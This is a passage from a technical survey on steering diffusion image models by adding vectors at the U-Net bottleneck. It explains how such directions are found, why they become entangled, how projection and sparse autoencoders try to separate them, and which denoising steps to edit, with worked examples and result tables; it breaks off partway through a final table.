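2. Compute $u = J_t v$ by differentiating $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, h_t + a v)$ with respect to the single number $a$, at $a = 0$.
3. Compute $J_t^{\top}u$ by differentiating the inner product $\langle \epsilon_\theta(x_t,h_t), u\rangle$ with respect to $h_t$, keeping $u$ fixed.
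4. Scale the result to length 1, use it as the new $v$, and repeat from step 2.

Each round multiplies the part of $v$ along a singular vector by the square of its singular value. If the largest singular value is twice the second largest, the part along the first singular vector grows four times as much as the part along the second in each round, and about 1,000 times as much over five rounds. To find several directions at once, Haas and colleagues ran the procedure on a set of vectors and made them orthogonal after each round.

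The resulting vectors opened and closed the eyes, moved the mouth and raised the eyebrows. Haas and colleagues computed each vector at a single timestep but added it at every timestep. Although each vector came from one face, it had a similar effect on other faces. In concurrent work, Yong-Hyun Park and colleagues instead analysed how the bottleneck responds to changes in the noisy image.

A mask can restrict the search to one region. Haas and colleagues multiplied the noise estimate by 1 inside the region and by 0 outside it before computing the Jacobian, which gave the directions that change that region most. The mask doesn't penalise changes elsewhere, so a direction found with a mask over the mouth could in principle alter the hair too. In their examples, the edits stayed mostly local.

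Both PCA and the Jacobian rank directions by the size of the change, but a large change may not match anything a person would name. *SCALEX* (2025), a paper on exploring these models at scale, criticises both methods because someone must inspect the edits by hand to work out what they mean.

### Comparing labelled images

With labels, the attribute has a name from the start. Take $n$ images with the attribute and $n$ without it, and average the difference between their activations:

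$$v_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_t^{+(i)} - h_t^{-(i)}\big)$$

The two images in a pair can show different people, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages.

Haas and colleagues generated faces, scored them for 40 attributes with a pretrained classifier, and estimated head pose with another network. For each attribute, they took the highest- and lowest-scoring faces as the two groups. This gave directions for age, glasses, smiling, apparent gender and head angle, and several could be added to the same picture. The smile direction became stable after a few labelled examples, while the same calculation on the starting noise $x_T$ needed more than 200 for a similar result.

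The method also works with real photographs. Haas and colleagues used pictures of 100 people with neutral and strong expressions and recorded the activations during DDIM inversion. This gave them directions for expressions such as happiness and surprise, which worked on generated faces.

The same methods work for speech. In *On the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion-Based Text-to-Speech Models*, Varshavsky-Hassid, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) used a mean difference at the bottleneck to change the perceived gender of synthetic voices. They also found that the first principal component had a correlation of 0.9 with the speaker's gender, while random projections had no significant correlation.

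#### A learned alternative to the mean difference

In *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026) collect activations from labelled real images. They add noise to the images with the formula used in training and run the U-Net once per image, at one fairly low noise level. This requires neither generation nor inversion.

They then train a predictor that separates the target class from everything else. Its gradient at each example shows which change in the activation would raise the predicted score fastest. Averaging the outer products of these gradients gives a matrix whose top eigenvectors are the directions along which the predicted score changes most, on average. They use this matrix to redefine the distance between activations, train a new predictor with that distance, and repeat the process. The final steering vector combines one to five of the top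 eigenvectors.

Wang and colleagues tested these vectors on a small unconditional model of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as "frog" and "truck". Steering alone produced the intended class in 94.8% of images, according to a separate classifier. In another test, they also corrected the image at high noise levels. Accuracy was 97.9% when they edited the last 8×8 encoder block, but only 47.4% when they edited the 4×4 bottleneck.

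### Why a smile can change someone's age

A mean difference contains everything that differs on average between the two groups. In CelebA, the celebrity dataset, Wang and colleagues report that 97% of the blond faces are female. Suppose that being blond adds a vector $u_b$ to the activation, that being female adds $u_f$, and that half of the other faces are female. The average for blond faces then contains $0.97\,u_f$ and the average for the others contains $0.5\,u_f$, so the "blond" direction is

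$$u_b + 0.47\,u_f.$$

If blond hair and feminine faces are correlated in the photographs used to find a blond-hair direction, adding that direction makes hair blonder and faces more feminine. Researchers call such a direction entangled. More photographs with the same proportions would make the estimate more precise, but they wouldn't remove the effect on femininity. Generated images don't help either, since a model trained on these photographs tends to reproduce their correlations.

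Adding a second direction can partly counteract this. Wang and colleagues built separate directions for hair and gender and combined them. They got the requested combination in 98.4% of attempts for men who weren't blond but only 68.4% for blond men, who make up 1% of the training images. A competing method that uses a classifier's gradients produced the requested combination in 46.7% of attempts for blond men.

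### Removing a correlated attribute

Haas and colleagues try to disentangle directions by linear projection. To keep a glasses direction $v_1$ from changing age, they subtract the part of it that lies along the age direction $v_2$:

$$v_{1\perp 2} = v_1 - \frac{\langle v_1, v_2\rangle}{\|v_2\|^2}\,v_2$$

The result is at right angles to $v_2$. The same method handles several unwanted attributes at once by removing the vector's component in the space their directions span.

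A bottleneck with only two numbers shows when this works. Suppose glasses raise the first number by 1 and old age raises the second by 1. Half of the people in the dataset wear glasses. Of those who do, 80% are old, and of those who don't, 20% are. The average activation is $(1, 0.8)$ with glasses and $(0, 0.2)$ without, so the glasses direction is

$$v_1 = (1, 0.8) - (0, 0.2) = (1, 0.6).$$

Adding it gives a person glasses and 60% of the change from young to old. If the age direction is exactly $(0, 1)$, the projection removes the ageing completely:

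$$(1, 0.6) - 0.6\,(0, 1) = (1, 0)$$

But an age direction computed from the same people is entangled too. Of the old people, 80% wear glasses, against 20% of the young, so the measured age direction is $v_2 = (0.6, 1)$. The projection now gives

$$(1, 0.6) - \frac{1.2}{1.36}\,(0.6, 1) \approx (0.47, -0.28).$$

If the user scales the projected vector up until the glasses fully appear, it becomes $(1, -0.6)$. The edit then makes the person younger by as much as the original direction made them older. Projection guarantees only that the edit is at a right angle to the measured age direction, so the edit can still change the person's age.

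Balanced groups would avoid the problem in this example. Old people with glasses average $(1, 1)$ and old people without them average $(0, 1)$, so the difference is $(1, 0)$. Balancing the groups requires enough examples of each combination, which is difficult when only 1% of the images show blond men.

#### How well it works on faces

Haas and colleagues tested projection on five attributes. They edited 100 random faces along each direction, repeated this ten times, and used CLIP to measure how much each attribute changed. The table gives the change before and after projection, with the intended attribute in bold.

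| Edit | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | **0.26 → 0.24** | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.08 → 0.04 | 0.31 → 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.03 |
| Glasses | 0.48 → 0.22 | **0.32 → 0.38** | 0.68 → 0.13 | 0.66 → 0.07 | 0.14 → 0.36 |
| Age | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.40 → 0.38 | **0.74 → 0.59** | 0.66 → 0.16 | 0.18 → 0.04 |
| Gender | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.08 | **0.66 → 0.39** | 0.09 → 0.07 |
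| Hat | 0.42 → 0.13 | 0.39 → 0.03 | 0.37 → 0.02 | 0.66 → 0.02 | **0.41 → 0.44** |

Before projection, the edits for smiling, glasses and hats each changed some other attribute more than their own. After projection, every edit changed its own attribute most. Comparisons between attributes are rough because CLIP scored them with different kinds of caption, but most unwanted effects also fell sharply when each attribute's scores were compared only with its own scores before projection.

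The correction did not always work. The glasses edit's effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36, almost as large as its effect on glasses. This may be an overcorrection like the one in the two-number example. The age edit still changed glasses about as much as before, and the gender edit lost two fifths of its intended effect.

Projection can also only remove an attribute if someone has computed its direction. If glasses correlate with wearing a tie and nobody has computed a tie direction, the glasses vector may keep its tie component. Even if the directions were perfect, making them orthogonal at the bottleneck wouldn't guarantee independent changes in the picture, because the decoder isn't linear.

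#### Matched pairs

Sun and colleagues compare two imitations of the same photograph instead of different groups of people. They make each pair with StyleGAN, an older type of generator that produces a picture in one pass and has internal channels that control fairly specific attributes. The two imitations differ only in the setting of one channel. The researchers add the same noise to both, run the diffusion model's U-Net on each, and record the difference at the bottleneck. They then train their network to predict this difference for the original photograph.

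StyleGAN never copies the photograph exactly, so comparing the edited imitation with the photograph would mix copying errors into the direction. Comparing the two imitations with each other avoids this. The pairs also remove correlations across the population, such as the one between glasses and age, but any entanglement inside StyleGAN's own channels remains.

On a set of face photographs, the method scored 0.08 on a measure of how far edits spread to other parts of the image, while Asyrp scored 0.18 (lower is better). Sun and colleagues also rotate the activation instead of adding to it, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the pairs.

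### Training many directions at once

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, train a whole set of directions together, without labels or captions. They rely on the idea that a useful direction should have a recognisable effect. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Generate a picture from random noise.
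2. Choose one of the $K$ directions at random, and a strength between $-S$ and $S$.
3. Generate a second picture from the same noise, adding the chosen direction at the bottleneck with Asyrp's asymmetric update.
4. Show both pictures to a second network, the reconstructor, which guesses the direction and the strength.
5. Adjust the directions and the reconstructor to improve the guess.

Two directions with the same effect would be impossible to tell apart, so training pushes the directions towards different effects. As in Asyrp, a small network computes each shift from $h_t$, but here the network has a separate output layer for each of the $K$ directions.

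When Zhang and colleagues used only a penalty on pixel changes to keep the pictures realistic, the network met its training objective by turning every handwritten digit into the same few meaningless patterns, which the reconstructor could recognise easily. They therefore added a discriminator, a third network trained to distinguish edited pictures from unedited ones, and also trained the directions so that the discriminator would classify edited pictures as unedited.

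The loss depends on the final image, so its gradient has to pass back through as many as 40 sampling steps. To save memory, Zhang and colleagues stored only the noisy image from each step and recomputed the activations one step at a time during the backward pass.

Sixteen people with experience in computer vision judged the results. They marked a direction as interpretable only if its effect was smooth, easy to name and consistent across eight examples.

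| | Digits | Anime faces | Celebrity faces | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of directions | 32 | 128 | 256 | 256 |
| Reconstructor chose the right direction | 77% | 85% | 93% | 87% |
| Average share of positive human marks | 52% | 36% | 28% | 31% |

On celebrity faces, guessing at random would give the right direction 0.4% of the time, so an accuracy of 93% means that the directions differ. But people could make sense of fewer than a third of them. A neural network can distinguish edits by subtle cues that have no simple name, or by mixtures of attributes. Zhang and colleagues set $K$ higher than the number of separate attributes they expected and found many mixtures, such as a direction that made digits both thicker and wider. The training does not reward separating thickness from width as long as the network can recognise the mixture.

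The discriminator did protect picture quality. FID on celebrity faces rose only from 15.8 to 16.7 with random edits.

### Sparse autoencoders aligned with captions

CASL (He et al.) starts from the problem of entanglement. It supposes that a direction such as Asyrp's smile vector is a sum of several simpler features, some of them unrelated to smiling. Finding those features would make it possible to use only the relevant ones.

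The first stage trains a sparse autoencoder on the bottleneck of a frozen model. The autoencoder handles each of the 64 locations separately. It expands the location's 512 numbers into a much longer list $z$ (65,536 numbers in the main experiments), then reconstructs the original 512 with a linear map. Its loss is

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1,$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero, so that each activation becomes a sum of relatively few features. With 65,536 features, the reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 0.993 to the originals on celebrity faces, and only about 1% of the features had an average value above the threshold for counting as active.

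These features have no names yet. In the second stage, He and colleagues learn a linear map $W$ from $z$ to a shift $\Delta h$, using 1,000 photographs for each attribute and the same kind of caption loss as Asyrp. They associate the caption with the features that have the largest weights in $W$.

The third stage edits with only the top few features, usually one. If $i$ is the chosen feature, $w_i$ its column in $W$ and $\alpha$ the strength, the shift at location $p$ is

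$$\Delta h(p) = \alpha\,z_i(p)\,w_i.$$

The direction $w_i$ is the same at every location, but the size of the shift depends on how active the feature is there. Where $z_i(p)$ is zero, the edit adds nothing, which could explain why the edits tend to leave the rest of the face unchanged. The main text describes adding the shift once during sampling, while the appendix describes adding it at every step from $t = 999$ to $t = 500$, so the exact procedure is uncertain.

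#### Did the features isolate the attributes?

CASL preserved identity better than Asyrp on all five facial attributes that He and colleagues tested. For smiling, its ArcFace similarity was 0.566, more than twice Asyrp's, and for blond hair it was 0.686, compared with 0.409 for Asyrp. But they chose CASL's edit strengths by eye, and a weaker edit preserves more of the face under any method.

CASL also had the highest precision (the ratio of intended to unintended change) on all five attributes, although its lead was small on all of them except smiling. For "big nose", it scored 1.060 and the next method scored 1.035, based on 32 images, with standard deviations above 0.6.

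The appendix repeats the measurement with other attribute classifiers, and CASL's lead mostly disappears. These are the precision scores for smiling, including SwiftEdit, a method that edits from a text prompt in one step:

| Classifier | CASL | Asyrp | SwiftEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (used in the main paper) | 4.47 | 3.20 | 3.36 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.24 | 3.49 | 4.52 |
| VGG16 | 3.63 | 3.74 | 4.68 |
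| ViT-B/16 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.43 |

CASL scores highest with only one of the four classifiers. The ratio also doesn't measure the size of the intended change. With VGG16, photographs that the model had inverted and regenerated without any edit scored 0.907 for "big nose", slightly above CASL's 0.902. He and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends heavily on the classifier and recommend comparing scores only within one classifier.

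In a separate test, He and colleagues measured how well the selected features predict an attribute. They trained linear classifiers on the features' values, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The best single feature identified smiling faces with 67% accuracy. Sixteen features reached 99% for smiling, but only 82% for "big nose" and 86% for "young". The information about a smile is therefore spread over several features. Yet editing with more than one feature lowered precision, especially in stronger edits, which suggests that the additional features also affect attributes other than the smile.

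## Why does it matter which denoising steps are edited?

A steering vector can change a feature only while the model is still forming it. The model forms the layout of a picture in the early steps, near pure noise, and the fine texture in the last steps. The effect of a vector therefore depends on its editing interval, the range of timesteps during which it is added.

### Coarse features come first

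Noise hides small details more thoroughly than large shapes. On the scale of the clean image, the noise in each pixel has standard deviation $s_t = \sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t}$. This noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so averaging over a block of $k \times k$ pixels divides its standard deviation by $k$ but preserves shapes larger than the block. The table gives the remaining noise for the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, with pixel values running from −1 (black) to 1 (white).

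| Timestep | One pixel | Average of 8×8 pixels | Average of 32×32 pixels | Average of a 256×256 picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 157 | 20 | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| 500 | 3.4 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

At $t = 500$ the noise on a single pixel exceeds the range from black to white, but the average brightness of a 32×32 block is still accurate to about 0.1. The network can therefore locate the head, but the noisy image gives it little information about the hair. At $t = 1000$ even the overall brightness of the picture is uncertain.

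Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, measured this order by restarting the sampler of a model trained on the 32×32 CIFAR-10 photographs. Khilar paused 320 pictures at each of 12 noise levels and finished each picture 12 times from each level with fresh noise, for a total of 46,080 restarts. A separate classifier labelled the results. Khilar called a question settled once 11 or more of a picture's 12 restarts gave the same answer as the original picture, provided that this also held at every lower noise level.

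The model settled whether a picture showed a vehicle or an animal at a median noise level $s_t$ of 2.4, and the exact class at 1.1. Comparisons between pairs of classes gave a similar ratio. For example, the model separated airplanes from frogs at roughly twice the noise level at which it separated cats from deer. The test covers one small dataset. A different definition of "settled" moves each estimate by about one grid step, a factor of 1.5, so the order is more certain than the exact levels.

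On Ho and colleagues' schedule, noise levels of 2.4 and 1.1 correspond to $t \approx 430$ and $t \approx 280$. These values don't apply to larger pictures. An object covers 64 times as many pixels in a 256×256 picture as in a 32×32 one, so averaging removes eight times as much noise. The model could therefore determine the same features at about eight times the noise level, or $t \approx 760$ and $t \approx 660$. This estimate is rough, but it shows why an editing interval from one model may be wrong for another.

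### How Asyrp chooses its interval

Kwon and colleagues look for the shortest editing interval that changes the picture enough. Asyrp always starts at $t = T$, so the rule only has to fix the last edited timestep, $t_{\text{edit}}$. They run the ordinary sampler from an inverted photograph $x$ and measure LPIPS$(x, P_t)$, the perceptual distance between the photograph and the predicted clean image. At $T$ the prediction looks little like the photograph, and the distance shrinks as sampling proceeds. Editing stops where the distance, averaged over 100 images, reaches

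$$\text{LPIPS}(x, P_{t_{\text{edit}}}) = 0.33 - \delta, \qquad \delta = 0.33\,d.$$

Here $d$ is the cosine distance between the CLIP vectors of the two captions, or 1 minus their similarity, so the threshold is 0.33 times the caption similarity. Kwon and colleagues found the figure 0.33 by trial, and judged that $P_t$ already shows nearly all the visual attributes of the photograph when its distance from the photograph is 0.33. The term $\delta$ lengthens the interval for attributes that need a larger change.

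The captions "face" and "smiling face" have a similarity of 0.899, so $d = 0.101$, $\delta = 0.033$ and the threshold is 0.297. On the face model, the distance falls to this value at $t = 513$, so the edit covers about half of the timesteps. "Photo" and "self-portrait by Frida Kahlo" have a similarity of only 0.443, so $d = 0.557$, $\delta = 0.184$ and the threshold is 0.146. The distance reaches this value at $t = 321$, so the edit covers about two thirds of the timesteps.

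| Training images | Change | Caption similarity | Threshold | Last edited timestep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face photographs | Smiling | 0.899 | 0.297 | 513 |
| Face photographs | Pixar style | 0.667 | 0.220 | 446 |
| Face photographs | Frida Kahlo self-portrait | 0.443 | 0.146 | 321 |
| Dogs | Happy | 0.883 | 0.291 | 430 |
| Dogs | Yorkshire terrier | 0.690 | 0.228 | 302 |
| Churches | Gothic | 0.912 | 0.301 | 371 |
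| Painted portraits | Smiling | 0.908 | 0.300 | 320 |

The editing interval for the same attribute can differ widely between models. The threshold for a smile is almost the same on photographs and painted portraits, but the portrait model's predictions take much longer to resemble the finished picture, so its edit runs until $t = 320$, while the edit on photographs stops at $t = 513$.

If the interval of edited steps is too short, the smile barely appears, and if it is too long, the edit makes unnecessary changes and degrades the picture. Kwon and colleagues showed this with example pictures, and also tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 for "young", "smiling" and "Pixar". They concluded that their formula gives about the longest interval that keeps the quality high.

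The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of timing from that of strength, because a longer interval also adds the vector more times. Caption similarity is also a rough guide to visual change. The starting caption is "photo" for Frida Kahlo but "person" for Nicolas Cage, and rewording either one would change the step at which editing stops, even though the desired picture is the same.

### How the bottleneck's response changes over time

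Kwon and colleagues' rule uses only the network's predictions. In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), Yong-Hyun Park, Kwon and colleagues instead measured which changes to the noisy image affect the bottleneck most, and how those changes differ between timesteps, images and prompts.

#### Measuring distance with the bottleneck

Ordinary pixel distance says little about a noisy image, since most small changes to $x_t$ only alter the noise. Park and colleagues therefore measure a change to $x_t$ by its effect on $h_t$. For a small change $v$, the bottleneck moves by $J_x v$, where

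$$J_x = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}, \qquad \|v\|_{\text{pb}}^2 = v^{\top} J_x^{\top} J_x\, v.$$

This is a pullback metric, which measures a change to a noisy image by the ordinary distance it moves the bottleneck activation in h-space. Suppose $v_1$ and $v_2$ change the pixels by the same amount, but $v_1$ moves the bottleneck by 3 units and $v_2$ by 0.1. Under the pullback metric, $v_1$ is 30 times as long as $v_2$. The method assumes that ordinary distance is meaningful in h-space, which Park and colleagues justify by the roughly linear behaviour of Asyrp's edits.

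The leading right singular vector of $J_x$ is the change of unit pixel length that is longest under this metric. It can be found by power iteration, which Haas and colleagues also used, but on a matrix describing how the output responds to the bottleneck. Each right singular vector $v_i$ has a partner $u_i$ in h-space, the direction in which the bottleneck moves when the image moves along $v_i$. The leading $u_i$, typically 50 of them, are the directions in which the bottleneck responds most strongly for that image at that timestep, and they span the local tangent space.

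To edit a photograph, Park and colleagues invert it to $x_T$, denoise it to a chosen $t$, find the $v_i$, change $x_t$ once, and finish sampling normally. Simply adding $v$ to $x_t$ sometimes gave noisy pictures, so they pass the change through the network first:

$$\tilde x_t = x_t + \gamma\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t + v) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength. Strictly speaking, this is not activation addition, because it changes the network's input and leaves the activations to follow. The results are still useful for choosing when to steer, because each edit happens at a single timestep.

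#### Broad changes early, local changes late

Edits at $T$ changed broad attributes such as age or an animal's species, while edits at $0.6T$ changed smaller ones such as nose colour or facial expression. The singular vectors showed the same trend. Near $T$ they contained mostly low spatial frequencies (smooth variations across large areas), and at lower timesteps they contained more high frequencies (fine patterns).

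Park and colleagues also compared the tangent spaces of 15 images. They measured the distance between two spaces as $\sqrt{\sum_k \theta_k^2}$, where the principal angles $\theta_k$ generalize the angle between two lines to higher-dimensional spaces. With 50 directions in each space, the distance is 0 if the spaces coincide and about 11.1 if every direction in one is perpendicular to the other. The average distance was smallest at $T$ and grew as sampling proceeded.

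The timestep also affects whether an edit can be reused on another image. To transfer a direction $v$, Park and colleagues convert it to its partner $u$, project $u$ onto the second image's tangent space, and convert the result back to a change in the second noisy image. The transferred edits had the same meaning as the originals at $T$, but the results were poor at $0.6T$. This is probably because $x_T$ contains almost no information about the picture, so the network responds to every input in much the same way, whereas by $0.6T$ its response depends on what the picture shows.

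Asyrp's vectors nevertheless work on many faces down to $t = 513$. Averaging over images may explain part of this, because it keeps what the images have in common, while a singular vector from a single image can be specific to that image. Asyrp also starts editing at $T$, where transfer is easiest.

#### Datasets and prompts

The tangent space changes more during sampling in models trained on more varied data. The tangent spaces at different timesteps were similar for a model trained on CelebA-HQ but differed much more for an ImageNet model, and models of flowers, churches, bedrooms, cats and horses supported the same trend. A single vector for all timesteps is therefore a better approximation on CelebA-HQ's aligned faces than on ImageNet, which fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that averaging the smile vector over timesteps made little difference.

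In Stable Diffusion, the prompt also affects the tangent space. Park and colleagues took 50 captions from a collection of everyday photographs and compared the tangent spaces they produced. Similar captions gave similar spaces, and this relation was strongest in the early steps. The distances between different captions' spaces stayed large until about $0.7T$ and then shrank, so the prompt had less influence on how the bottleneck responded after that point. The experiment measured the bottleneck and not the finished pictures, so the prompt may still have a visible effect later.

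A direction found with a prompt also tends to match that prompt. The three leading directions found with the prompt "lion" all made an animal more lion-like, whereas those found without a prompt had varied effects.

Park and colleagues report two main limitations. Their edit to add a beard turned a woman into a man, probably because the training data contain few women with beards. In Stable Diffusion, moving steadily along some directions changed the picture abruptly.

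In *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2026), Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues question a related use of pullback metrics. They prove that a metric pulled back from the finished image to the starting noise through the deterministic sampler captures no structure in the data beyond ordinary pixel distance. The proof doesn't invalidate Park and colleagues' measurements, because those use a different map, from the noisy image to the bottleneck at a single step.

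### Why a feature has a critical window

A sampler settles many features of an image within a limited range of noise levels, which theorists call a critical window, rather than gradually over the whole run. In 2023, Gabriel Raya and Luca Ambrogioni described this transition as spontaneous symmetry breaking, a physics term for a system that leaves a balanced state and falls to one side. Giulio Biroli and colleagues analysed it as a phase transition, which they call speciation. The simplest example is a dataset with two clusters of images.

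#### Two Gaussian clusters

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of smiling and neutral faces, and each group forms a Gaussian cluster. The centres are a distance $D$ apart, where $D^2$ is the sum of their squared differences over all pixel values. Within a cluster, each pixel value has variance $\sigma_0^2$. Adding noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ leaves the centres in place and raises the variance to $v = \sigma_0^2 + \sigma^2$.

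Only the position along the line between the two centres distinguishes the clusters. Call this position $m$, with the neutral centre at $-D/2$, the midpoint at 0 and the smiling centre at $D/2$. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that a noisy image came from the smiling cluster:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{smiling}\mid x)}{P(\text{neutral}\mid x)} = \frac{(m + D/2)^2 - (m - D/2)^2}{2v} = \frac{D\,m}{v}$$

For a noisy smiling face, $m$ has mean $D/2$ and variance $v$. The log-odds therefore have mean $\lambda/2$ and variance $\lambda$, where

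$$\lambda = \frac{D^2}{v}.$$

When $\lambda$ is far below 1, the random part is much larger than the evidence, and the image could still become either kind of face. The outcome is practically certain once $\lambda$ is large. Khilar shows that, with a perfect network and a sampler that adds fresh noise, the probability from Bayes' rule is also the probability that sampling from that point ends in a smile.

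The sampler follows the gradient of the log-density. Along $m$ this is

$$\frac{1}{v}\left[-m + \frac{D}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{D\,m}{2v}\right)\right] \approx \left(\frac{D^2}{4v} - 1\right)\frac{m}{v} \quad \text{near } m = 0.$$

While $\sqrt v$ is above $D/2$, the bracket on the right is negative and the gradient points towards the midpoint, where the noisy images form a single group. Once $\sqrt v$ drops below $D/2$, the gradient points away from the midpoint and the group splits in two, which is the symmetry breaking.

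The same model also gives the best time to push. With a deterministic sampler, a face ends up smiling if $m$ is positive. A push of size $a$ towards smiling changes the outcome only for images between $-a$ and 0, which for a small push is a share of about

$$a\,\frac{e^{-D^2/(8v)}}{\sqrt{2\pi v}}.$$

This share is largest at $\sqrt v = D/2$, where the group splits. The values in the table are for a negligible $\sigma_0$ and a push of size $D/10$.

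| Noise level $\sigma$ | $\lambda$ | Noisy images already nearer the right centre | Outcomes changed by the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2D$ | 0.25 | 60% | 1.9% |
| $D$ | 1 | 69% | 3.5% |
| $D/2$ | 4 | 84% | 4.8% |
| $D/4$ | 16 | 98% | 2.3% |
| $D/8$ | 64 | more than 99.9% | 0.03% |

An early push has little effect because the noise is much larger than the push, but a stronger vector can make up for this. A late push fails because almost every image already lies close to one of the centres, so changing the outcome takes a push of about $D/2$, half the difference between a neutral and a smiling face.

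#### Why large features have earlier windows

The window's position depends on $D$, which is larger when more pixels differ. The next table applies the two-cluster model to a 256×256 colour picture using Ho and colleagues' schedule, again assuming $\sigma_0$ is negligible. The sizes are only illustrative.

| Difference between the two versions | $D$ | Timestep where $\sigma = D$ | Timestep where $\sigma = D/4$ |
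|---|---|---|---|
| Half the picture changes by 0.5 | 157 | 1000 | 850 |
| A mouth-sized area (32×64) changes by 0.2 | 16 | 740 | 520 |
| An 8×8 detail changes by 0.2 | 2.8 | 460 | 190 |

When two groups of faces differ in background, denoising settles which group an image will belong to almost at once. It settles a difference in the mouth around the middle of the process and a difference in a small detail near the end. Real faces also vary within each group, which makes the groups harder to tell apart and delays the choice between them.

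Real groups are also rarely the same size. If 75% of the faces are neutral, the single group drifts towards the neutral centre instead of splitting evenly, and a separate smiling group appears later, at a lower noise level. Khilar calls this a fold.

The window looks narrower or wider depending on how one measures time. In *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026) let the number of pixel values $d$ grow, with $D^2$ growing in proportion. In a process that multiplies the image by $e^{-t}$ and keeps the total variance constant, the decision falls near $t = \tfrac12 \ln d$. The window's width stays fixed, so it takes up a smaller share of the run in larger images. If one uses $\sigma$ as time, as some newer models do, the window's width and its distance from zero both grow in proportion to $\sqrt d$. Handke and colleagues say the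 practical importance of this difference is unclear.

*On the Fisher Geometry of Diffusion Models' Latent Space* (Esteban-Casadevall, Karczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that different noise schedules give the same geometry under mild assumptions, and links the geometry's curvature to behaviour like a phase transition. The shared geometry also suggests that an editing window corresponds to noise levels rather than step numbers.

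#### Beyond Gaussians

Real images don't form two neat Gaussian clusters. In *Critical windows* (2024), Marvin Li and Sitan Chen set out to prove that such windows exist for a much broader family of data. Their error bounds grew with the dimension. In *Blink of an eye* (2025), Li, Karan and Chen removed that dependence and most of the assumptions.

Their theorem concerns an experiment that adds noise to a finished picture and then denoises it. Start with a cat. If the noise is strong enough to make cats look like other animals, but too weak to make animals look like vehicles, denoising produces a random animal. Formally, let $\epsilon$ limit the remaining difference between noisy cats and noisy animals in general, and let $\epsilon^2$ limit the overlap between noisy animals and everything else. The distribution of results then differs from that of all animals by at most

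$$\epsilon\left(1 + \frac{\max(1, W)}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $W$ is the ratio of non-animals to animals in the data. The difference here is total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The proof doesn't guarantee that a suitable noise level exists. If cats still look distinct from dogs when animals begin to blur into vehicles, the theorem has nothing to apply to.

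For two Gaussian clusters with centres at $\pm\mu$ and variance 1, Li and colleagues place the window between $\ln\|\mu\| - \ln\ln\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}$ and $\ln\|\mu\| + \ln\frac{2}{\epsilon}$, with time measured as in the $e^{-t}$ process. Its width does not depend on the dimension, and at $\epsilon = 0.1$ it is about 4.4, or a factor of roughly 80 in noise level. The bound is therefore looser than the range in the two-cluster table, where most images settle into one cluster within a factor of 8.

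### Tests on trained models

Handke and colleagues looked for these critical windows by tracking how uncertain a picture's class was during sampling. At each step they compared the network's predictions with and without the class label, and used the difference to update the probability that the picture belonged to that class. The uncertainty falls fastest inside these windows.

In an ImageNet model, most classes had a single window at intermediate noise levels, but its position varied between classes. "Tiger shark" had a broad window at high noise, while "paintbrush" had one at much lower noise. This may be because recognising a shark depends mostly on coarse shapes and colours, while recognising a brush depends on finer ones.

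In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Handke and colleagues started from the prompt "a wooden chair" and added one attribute at a time. The model determined blue walls and a black-and-white look early in denoising, began forming a window later, and determined the presence of a cat last. Changing a prompt can alter more of the picture than intended, so these results don't isolate each attribute perfectly.

When Handke and colleagues applied classifier-free guidance throughout sampling, the classes of the ImageNet model's images became fixed at higher noise levels, and so earlier in sampling, than without guidance. An editing interval chosen on an unguided model may therefore end too late for a guided one, or miss much of the period when the class is being determined.

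Khilar compared trained models with their training data. A simple calculation from each class's average image and pixel covariance predicted the noise levels at which pairs of classes separate. The correlation was 0.89, so this Gaussian approximation captures much of the order in which the pairs separate. EDM, a strong model from NVIDIA, separated the classes at nearly the same noise levels as the training data after Khilar corrected for its tendency to generate some classes too often. Ho and colleagues' older model separated them at about 0.8 times the expected noise level, which is later in sampling. Two models trained on the same images can therefore have somewhat different windows.

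### Steering in separate time windows

The most direct evidence about which interval of steps to edit comes from adding the same kind of vector at different stages of sampling. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) did this at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*. They trained separate sparse autoencoders, each with 5,120 features, on activations from the first, middle and last of 50 sampling steps. They named each feature by checking which objects in the finished images overlapped with the places where it was active.

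Tinaz and colleagues tried to move an object to a chosen quarter of the picture by adding the object's feature vectors at the bottleneck locations inside that quarter and subtracting them elsewhere. They tested ten objects, such as a dog, a book and a car, in all four quarters, and used a segmentation network to find where the object ended up.

In another experiment, Tinaz and colleagues tried to change a picture's overall look by adding one feature vector at every location. They used features for a cartoon look, a painting, and a beach with sea and sand. Across 1,000 prompts, they counted an edit as successful if the CLIP similarity between the picture and the feature's associated words increased at all.

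| Edited steps | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit successful | Average change in CLIP similarity | LPIPS after style edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, $T$ to $0.6T$ | 80% | 69% | +0.007 | 0.653 |
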